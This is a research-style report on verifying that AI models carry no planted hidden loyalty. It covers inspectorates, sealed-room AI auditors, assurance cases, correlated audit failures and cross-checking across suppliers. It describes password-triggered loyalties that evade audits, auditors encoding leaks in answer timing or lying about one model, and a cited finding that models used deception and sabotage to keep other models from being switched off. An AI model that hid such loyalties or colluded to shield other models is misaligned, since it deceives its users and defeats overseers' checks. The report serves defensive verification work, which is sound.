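Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other in 95% of the two-sided arrangements, and an international body did the inspecting in 47% of those involving many states. A neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate for any AI treaty with many members. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which uses the same data, suggests starting with governments overseeing their own companies and building an international inspectorate later. A drawback of this sequence is that a government could at first be responsible for inspecting a model whose hidden allegiance it had ordered.

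An inspectorate would struggle to hire because inspectors for the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Human inspectors also remember what they see. Baker and colleagues consider using AI auditors instead, because their memory can be wiped and, unlike fixed software, they can choose new tests based on earlier results. An AI auditor could examine the weights and training data in a sealed room and report only an agreed answer. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI systems will be capable and reliable enough to do this.

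The amount such an inspector could leak is easy to limit. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers carry at most 125 bytes, about a sentence of text. That is far too little to hold a model's weights, though it could be enough for a password or a valuable training setting. The room should also release answers at fixed times, because the inspector could otherwise encode information in the timing of its answers.

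Deciding whose AI should do the inspecting is much harder. A Chinese ministry would have to wonder whether an American company's inspector has a hidden allegiance of its own, and an American developer whether a Chinese company's inspector would call every American model disloyal. Scher and Thiergart suggest using an AI system that both sides trust, but note that this would require favourable progress in AI. Each side would also first have to establish that this system has no hidden allegiance.

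Each side could instead bring its own inspector. If both found nothing, the ministry would at least have a report from an inspector it had chosen. If they disagreed, a neutral country could test both inspectors on a mix of clean models and models in which it had planted loyalties. But an inspector might recognise the American model by its style and lie only about that one. The neutral country could prevent this by making all the test models from copies of the American model. If that model were disloyal, however, the "clean" copies would be disloyal too, and an honest inspector that said so would look biased.

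A better rule is that an inspector must support any accusation with prompts that reproduce the favouritism. The developer's side could then rerun them with the names changed, which would usually expose a false accusation. Because the prompts would reveal more than a yes or no, the two sides would need to agree beforehand on when the inspector may release them. A finding of no hidden loyalty cannot be checked this way, so the ministry would have to judge it by how often its inspector had found planted loyalties in the past.

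### Measures that build confidence

States that can't agree on inspections often settle for confidence-building measures, such as notifications and visits, which reduce suspicion without proving compliance. The best-known come from Cold War Europe. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states promised to announce military exercises of at least 13,000 troops 42 days in advance, to invite observers to larger ones, and to accept a few inspections at short notice. The Vienna Document, which replaced it in 1990, added a yearly exchange of information about forces. Later versions lowered the thresholds to 9,000 troops for announcing an exercise and 13,000 for inviting observers.

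These measures have a mixed record. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced an exercise with 12,700 troops, just under the number at which they would have had to invite observers, and several Western governments believed the real number was much higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia why it was massing troops near the border. The document requires an answer within 48 hours. Russia gave none, which was a warning but did not show what it would do, and it invaded within two weeks.

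Sarah Shoker and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley. They discuss six kinds of measure, which bear on hidden allegiances to different degrees:

| Measure | How it could reduce suspicion of a hidden allegiance | Why it would not prove there is none |
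|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | A ministry that finds sabotaged code can ask about it before retaliating | The other side can lie |
| Sharing incidents | States warn each other about poisoned data and planted loyalties | A state can leave out the ones it planted |
| System cards | Developers say whether they tested for loyalty to named people | They choose the tests and may not publish all the results |
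| Watermarks and records of origin | Users can tell which company's model wrote a text | The text may still be slanted |
| Joint red-teaming and crisis exercises | Both sides learn how well their auditors find planted loyalties | An attacker may plant a kind that the exercise did not cover |
| Sharing datasets and tests | Both sides can run the same tests on their own and each other's models | A developer can train its model to pass tests it has seen |

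A state with disloyal models could take part in all six measures, so a rival learns very little from its participation unless such states are less likely than others to take part. They may be slightly less likely, since every visit and every shared test carries some risk of discovery. Once participation is routine, a later refusal is also more informative. If a developer had announced every new version to foreign customers for three years and then released one without notice, those customers would have good reason to ask why.

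Governments have so far taken mostly small steps. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on its governance. These may help states agree on the risks, but neither involves inspecting models. In 2026 Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran private tests on Google's Gemini without showing the company its questions. This is closer to what a worried ministry would need, because a foreign government examined an American company's model. But Singapore is on good terms with Washington, so the tests don't show that such an arrangement would work between rivals who distrust each other.

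Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can create opportunities for arms control between rivals. A joint exercise in finding planted loyalties would be a good choice if the United States and China wanted to start modestly. They could run it on an open model, so neither would have to reveal its own models' weights, and each could keep its best detection methods for use at home. Each would learn how often its own auditors find loyalties planted by the other side's engineers, which would help it judge how far to trust those auditors when they later find nothing.

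## Combining the evidence for a customer, a regulator and a rival state

No single kind of evidence shows that a model has no hidden allegiance, so a developer has to combine several. Engineers in other industries do this with an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and states every assumption. If the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that a good case covers a system's whole life, since an aircraft's safety depends on the decisions engineers make throughout development and not only on whether it passes tests.

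### A case for a fictional developer

Suppose an American company called Alder wants to sell a model to a ministry, which will use it to compare bids and summarise documents. The claim "our model has no hidden allegiance" covers every possible input, so Alder can't support it. It could support a narrower one: version 3 of the model, as this ministry receives it, does not favour any of 25 named people, companies and governments in those two tasks. Four claims lie beneath it:

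| Claim | Alder's evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An examination found no allegiance | Matched tests and a white-box audit, by a firm that caught 60% of planted loyalties | A real attacker's loyalty is no harder to find than the planted ones |
| Alder trained the model as declared | Records of data and changes, with hashes sent to an outside body during training | The records were complete and true when Alder made them |
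| The ministry receives the examined model | Signed reports from the chips, and reruns of sampled answers | Nobody has extracted the chips' secret keys |
| Later versions keep the property | A fresh audit and data check before every update | The ministry refuses versions that the auditors have not approved |

The narrow claim could be true even if the model served a 26th party, so Alder should explain how it chose the names. Writers of assurance cases call a specific doubt like this a "defeater". According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), people deciding whether to release a model benefit from knowing how much confidence the claim deserves and where the main doubts lie. Alder's defeaters would include the possibility that only a password activates the model's loyalty, and the possibility that the chief executive altered the records.

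### Which suspects the evidence covers

For each suspect, the next table lists the evidence available in December 2026 that the suspect, if guilty, could not easily have falsified.

| Claim | Stranger who poisons public data | Rogue engineer | Alder's leaders | Alder's own government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An examination found no allegiance | Outside audit | Outside audit | Outside audit, if the auditors can confirm which weights they have | Audit by someone this government cannot pressure |
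| Alder trained the model as declared | Logs of where documents came from | Records that the engineer cannot edit | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| The ministry receives the examined model | Not needed, since a stranger cannot swap the model | Attestation and reruns | Attestation, if outsiders guard the machines | **Empty** if the government can direct the chip maker |
| Later versions keep the property | Data check on every update | Several approvals and a fresh audit | Fresh audit only | Fresh audit only, by someone this government cannot pressure |

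The most serious gap is in the training records, because Alder's leaders choose the people who keep them and can dismiss them. Hashes don't help if a record was false when Alder hashed it. Zero-knowledge proofs of training might narrow the gap, but their designers don't expect a proof of concept until around mid-2029.

For now, the best evidence about a disloyal leadership may come from employees. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says whistleblower protection can help staff credibly support their employer's true claims as well as expose false ones. An engineer's statement that the records are accurate is stronger evidence if the engineer could safely have said they weren't. But if only three people knew about a plot to give a model a hidden allegiance, everyone else could sincerely vouch for false records.

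### Why layers do not simply multiply

Three independent checks that each miss 30% of disloyal models would together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one compromise defeats all three. For example, Alder's chief executive might give the auditors a clean copy of the model and edit the records to match. The chance of missing a disloyal model becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027 = 12.4%

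A fourth independent check would lower this only to 10.7%, and no number of further checks could bring it below 10%. Halving the chance of the shared compromise instead would lower it to 7.6%. In general, if c is the chance of a shared compromise and each of n otherwise independent checks misses a share m of hidden allegiances, the chance that all of them miss one is c + (1 − c)mⁿ. Once mⁿ is small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared compromise.

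The evidence should therefore come from parties who could not all be corrupted together. A verifier can check this by taking each suspect in turn, setting aside everything that suspect could have altered, and judging whether the rest is still persuasive. If the suspect is Alder's chief executive, the verifier would set aside the internal red team's findings, the system card and most of the logs. That leaves the ministry's own tests, an outside audit of weights that match those in service, and statements by protected employees.

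Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten would fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed in the same cases. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often.

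Checks can also fail together without anyone corrupting them. Suppose a quarter of disloyal models act disloyally only when given a password that no check can find, and each check misses one in 15 of the rest. Each check then misses 30% of disloyal models, and all three together miss about 25%, compared with 2.7% if they failed independently.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how combining two arguments affects confidence in safety software. One argument rests on tests and the other on a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. But a mistake in the specification could undermine both arguments, since the people who judge the test results may make the same mistake. Littlewood and Wright also found that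 favourable new evidence can reduce overall confidence. With Alder, this might happen if years of training records contained no mistakes. A reader might suspect that someone had tidied them, and then doubt the tests that the same staff had helped to run.

Alder's list of 25 names resembles the specification. If the auditors use it to choose their tests and the data reviewers use it to search the training records, both will miss a principal who isn't on it. The ministry and the auditors should therefore draw up separate lists.

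### What several suppliers can check for one another

Banerjee argues that hidden loyalties are uncorrelated across companies. A loyalty exists only if a principal planted it, and one principal is unlikely to have planted one at every frontier developer. A government that suspects one model could therefore have Claude, Gemini and GPT work on the same problem and check one another's answers. This protects less well against accidental misalignment, because every company may fail to align its models if alignment is very hard.

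The argument shows that the other models probably have no wish to hide the favouritism. They could still fail to notice it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth from its size k and the average correlation r between its members' errors:

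independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three suppliers with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7.

Choosing models from different families helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers with miss rates p and q both miss the same thing:

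pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

In one experiment with probes, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two checkers each miss 30% of cases, choosing them from different families lowers the share both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping them in the same family but improving one so that it misses 20% would lower the share to 12.6%. A customer should therefore choose the second supplier mainly for how well its model detects planted favouritism. The correlations come from judging simple statements, and errors in spotting favouritism may be more or less correlated.

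Software has the same problem. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of code written by 12 AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Shared errors may also become more common, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

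The ministry also has to decide what happens when the models disagree. Suppose three models each choose between two bids and the majority wins. If the two honest models disagree on 20% of the choices, a disloyal third model decides all of those. The ministry should send split decisions to a person and record which company each model favoured, since repeated dissents by one model in favour of the same company would be evidence of loyalty to it.

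One actor could also compromise several suppliers. A poisoned web page may end up in every company's training data, and a government could give the same secret order to all the developers in its territory. A Chinese ministry that bought three American models would have little protection against the US government. Banerjee also thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest, leaving no comparable model to check its own. A checking model might also protect the model it is checking. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used deception and sabotage to keep other models from being switched off.

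### A package for a customer

A customer can already gather most of the evidence it needs. It can ask for an outside audit with a published detection rate, run matched tests on its own past work, and use a second supplier's model to check important answers. Proof of which model is answering is harder to get. Some services offer it for open models, but Anthropic has not said that Claude's customers can check the signatures it uses internally.

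Contract terms can cover part of what the customer cannot check. Alder could promise to announce every new version, keep the old one available for 90 days, disclose any instruction that applies only to this customer, and let auditors publish adverse findings. Breaking these promises would make Alder liable and could help the customer obtain records in court. But the promises won't reveal a hidden allegiance, and they offer little protection if a government secretly orders Alder to break them.

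How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm the model could do. Suppose a hospital initially puts the chance that Alder's model is disloyal at 2%, the audit catches 60% of disloyal models, and the second supplier's model catches half of those the audit misses. After two clean results, the chance falls to about 0.4%. If disloyalty would cost the hospital $5 million a year in overpriced supplies, the expected loss is about $20,000 a year, and another $200,000 audit would not be worth buying. A defence ministry might find the same 0.4% far too high.

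### A package for a regulator

A regulator with legal powers can obtain evidence that Alder's leaders do not control. It can copy logs without warning and compare them with hashes that Alder published earlier. It can also question engineers separately under oath and demand records from the companies that sold Alder its data. If Alder rents its computers, the cloud company's records should show any large undeclared training run, although a short run that gave a model a hidden loyalty might not stand out.

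The regulator should combine these powers with white-box access and test its auditors on copies of Alder's model with planted loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. Otherwise, the regulator might use one of Alder's models to look for a loyalty that Alder's models share.

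The European Commission can already demand documents and examine models under its legal powers. The six companies that signed the White House accord have only promised to hire auditors, though Stan reports that each must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. That timetable would be a good place to commit to tamper-evident training records. No regulator yet has a tool that reliably finds a loyalty in a model's internals, or a complete set of training records for a frontier model and the older models that helped make it.

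A government regulator might not check whether a model is secretly loyal to that government. In *Conflict of Interest*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that the American agencies able to examine frontier models are all in the executive branch, which also awards contracts to the developers, controls chip exports and can bring antitrust cases. A company might even build in a bias that nobody requested, hoping for favourable treatment. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team with legal authority to test the models that the government uses.

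They argue that developers would benefit too. If an official pressed Alder to plant a loyalty, Alder could reply that the outside evaluators would find it. That reply is a little optimistic, since auditors have missed many planted loyalties, but even a moderate chance of exposure might deter an official who could lose their career.

### A package for a rival state

A Chinese ministry would reject most of the evidence in Alder's case, because the US government might be able to influence the auditors, the chip maker and the witnesses. It would need evidence it had helped to produce. Alder could publish hashes of its weights, serving software and training data, then install the model on a machine that both sides had sealed and kept under guard. The ministry could run its own secret tests there, using simple equipment that engineers from both countries had designed and inspected at random.

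The same arrangement should apply to a Chinese model that Americans use. Each side would then have to accept the same equipment in its own data centre that it had helped build for the other side's, so both would have a reason to make sure the equipment does not leak information. Either side could withdraw access if the other obstructed an inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly proposes purpose-built checking hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. It predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, so the ministry should not expect this package to cover drones.

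Hashes, seals and guarded rooms are available now, but jointly built equipment that could check a frontier model at scale is not, and neither China nor the United States has agreed to such inspections. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that after a summit in September the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. As of 17 November, they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Researchers from both countries are working on more ambitious steps. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that some methods are more mature than others.

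Even the full package would leave the training records largely unchecked. It might justify using Alder's model to translate public documents, but probably not to write software for the Chinese military.

### Doing without proof

Alder could avoid much of the argument by publishing its weights. Anyone could examine them, and a customer could run the model without wondering which version was answering. Researchers could return to the weights years later with better methods, so an attacker could never be sure that a loyalty would stay hidden. But publication permanently gives the model to competitors and criminals, and it does not reveal the training data. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that people can already train open models to have loyalties that black-box audits miss. Someone could add a loyalty to a published model and pass off the altered copy as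 the original, although comparing hashes would expose this.

Publishing a model's weights may not persuade a rival government either. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, but the United States ordered its civilian agencies to remove the company's products and services, according to Tao (2026), *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, in China's state-run Global Times. The order is weak evidence about open weights, since the government may have acted because using DeepSeek's own services can send data to China.

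Customers who host a closed model themselves can be sure it isn't secretly swapped for another, but its weights may already contain a hidden loyalty. Their most dependable protection is to limit what any one model may do. The expected harm is the chance that the model is disloyal multiplied by the damage it could cause, so cutting the possible damage tenfold reduces expected harm as much as cutting the chance tenfold, and customers can do it without Alder's cooperation. The ministry could let the model recommend small purchases but not approve them, keep it off networks it doesn't need, and have another company's model review its code.

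Such limits make the model less useful, and the ministry may relax them as staff come to rely on it. They also work poorly against influence that builds up over many small decisions. A model that only writes briefings could still slant thousands of them slightly towards one government.

### Could the whole exercise become theatre?

Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely rubber-stamps a decision. The developer writes the case and wants approval, so it has an incentive to collect favourable evidence and leave out awkward possibilities. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases because of how they affect people's thinking, and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence.

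False confidence could be harmful. Suppose a certificate rightly halves the ministry's estimate of the probability that Alder's model is disloyal, but also leads the ministry to give the model ten times as much power to do harm. The expected harm then rises fivefold. Crypto AG's customers might have protected their messages better if they had trusted its machines less.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, instead of justifying a finished product. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also suggests reading each safety case beside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because the British Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. A risk case seems more useful for hidden allegiances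 than for ordinary accidents, because a human attacker will look for whatever the developer's case leaves out.

The objection is strong against a certificate that says only "passed", but weaker against a case that gives detection rates, lists its empty cells and lapses when the model changes, because the ministry can see which risks it still has to limit. An outside firm could also test the certifiers by planting a loyalty in a copy of Alder's model, forging the training records to match, and submitting the copy and records for approval without telling them. If the certifiers approved the copy, the ministry would have little reason to trust their approval of the real model.
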